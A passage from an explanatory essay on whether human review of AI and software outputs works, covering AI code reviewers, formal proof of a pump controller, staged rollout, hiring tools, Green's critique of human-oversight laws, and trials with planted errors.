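| AI reviewer | Known kinds of fault, in far more code or CVs than a person could read | Faults that the AI doesn't recognise, possibly including those made by similar models |

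Formal proof uses mathematics to show that a program obeys a rule in every possible case, not just the tested ones. But it covers only the rules that someone thinks to check. In the earlier pump example, engineers could correctly prove that the program always switches the pump off when its calculated level reaches 4.2 metres. The tank would still overflow after the sensor's wire broke, because the program would calculate a level of zero. Engineers would discover this fault if they tried to prove that the pump stops whenever the sensor's current falls below 3.6 milliamps, because the proof would fail.

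Proof works well for a short pump program with clear safety rules, though it usually takes specialist skills. It is much less useful in hiring, where nobody can write a complete rule for what makes someone good at a job. An engineer could prove that a hiring tool never reads the field for an applicant's sex, but the tool might still infer the applicant's sex from a women's football club on the CV.

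Staged rollout reveals a problem only if it occurs during the trial. If a sensor's wire breaks once every ten years on average, a one-month trial at one pumping station has less than a 1% chance of including a break. Engineers can deliberately disconnect the sensor instead, but again they have to think of testing that failure. As originally written, California's SB 1011 would have required a staging period for high-risk systems, which would have had the same limitation.

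AI reviewers can read every line without getting tired, and an organisation can test them on thousands of planted faults overnight. The experiments described earlier measured how many planted faults people found, so they don't show whether an AI reviewer would have found more. The most important result is how many faults remain after both a person and an AI have looked.

Suppose a program has 100 faults and an AI reviewer finds 60. A person who normally finds 40% of faults would find 16 of the remaining 40 if these were no harder for people to find than other faults, leaving 24. But the faults that an AI misses may also be hard for people to notice. If the person found only four, 36 would remain. A utility should therefore test its engineers on faults that its AI reviewer has missed.

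In hiring, these checks don't yet justify removing people altogether. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 works on AI in recruitment and found none establishing that AI can safely make final employment decisions alone. They chose the works to represent different kinds of system, so there may be evidence in work they didn't include.

### Should organisations have to prove that review works?

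Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask. He also thinks the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that a person has the final say.

Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", not the software, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible than the officers who used it.

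He proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. It would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and trustworthy enough for the stakes. It would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that using it improves their decisions. Researchers would first run quick, cheap experiments with ordinary people, and then run experiments with the professionals who would do the job. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff used the algorithm.

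The Parliament Magazine article made a related proposal while the AI Act was still a draft. Under that proposal, the Act would have required randomised trials of whether people can oversee each high-risk system. If a system had biases that reviewers couldn't prevent, nobody could have used it in that form.

An employer or utility could run such a trial fairly cheaply with planted errors. It might randomly assign half of its reviewers to judge before seeing the AI's answer. To have a good chance of noticing a rise in the detection rate from 40% to 60%, it would need roughly 100 planted errors in each group, and more if a few reviewers handled most of them. A utility with two engineers would struggle to do this alone, but several such utilities could share a trial. Green's second step is harder to apply to private employers, which have no equivalent of a city council to approve their tools.

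Some evidence is less damning than Green's account. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on tools that advise judges about the risk a defendant poses. In the first randomised trial in real courts, with 1,891 cases, the tool had no detectable effect on the main outcomes. The paper also found little sign that judges relied on such tools too much. The trial's result still supports Green's demand for evidence, since a court would have little reason to buy a tool without a detectable effect on those outcomes.

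Others may object that human review has purposes besides accuracy. Green cites the philosopher Reuben Binns, who argues that justice for individuals requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. On this view, the applicant who has a career gap from caring for family may be owed a person's consideration even if a tool would predict job performance just as well. The legal scholar Aziz Huq is more sceptical of a general right to a human decision. Green would leave some decisions entirely to people, particularly those that need a lot of discretion and have no trustworthy algorithm.

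If people are owed a human decision, a recruiter who spends two seconds on each application hasn't given them one. The argument supports proper consideration, perhaps for fewer applicants or at their request, but not token approval of every score. It has little force for code, because residents are owed a pump that doesn't flood their street, not a human reading of its program.

Even if someone must be answerable when things go wrong, the law can make an organisation answerable without a person approving each output. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its AI and forbids it to use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm to patients. That responsibility continues when doctors stop approving every prescription.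 A utility could likewise name a manager who answers for its pump programs and can delay them. Unlike the engineer who approves code late on a Friday, that manager could also hire another reviewer or pay for a second sensor.
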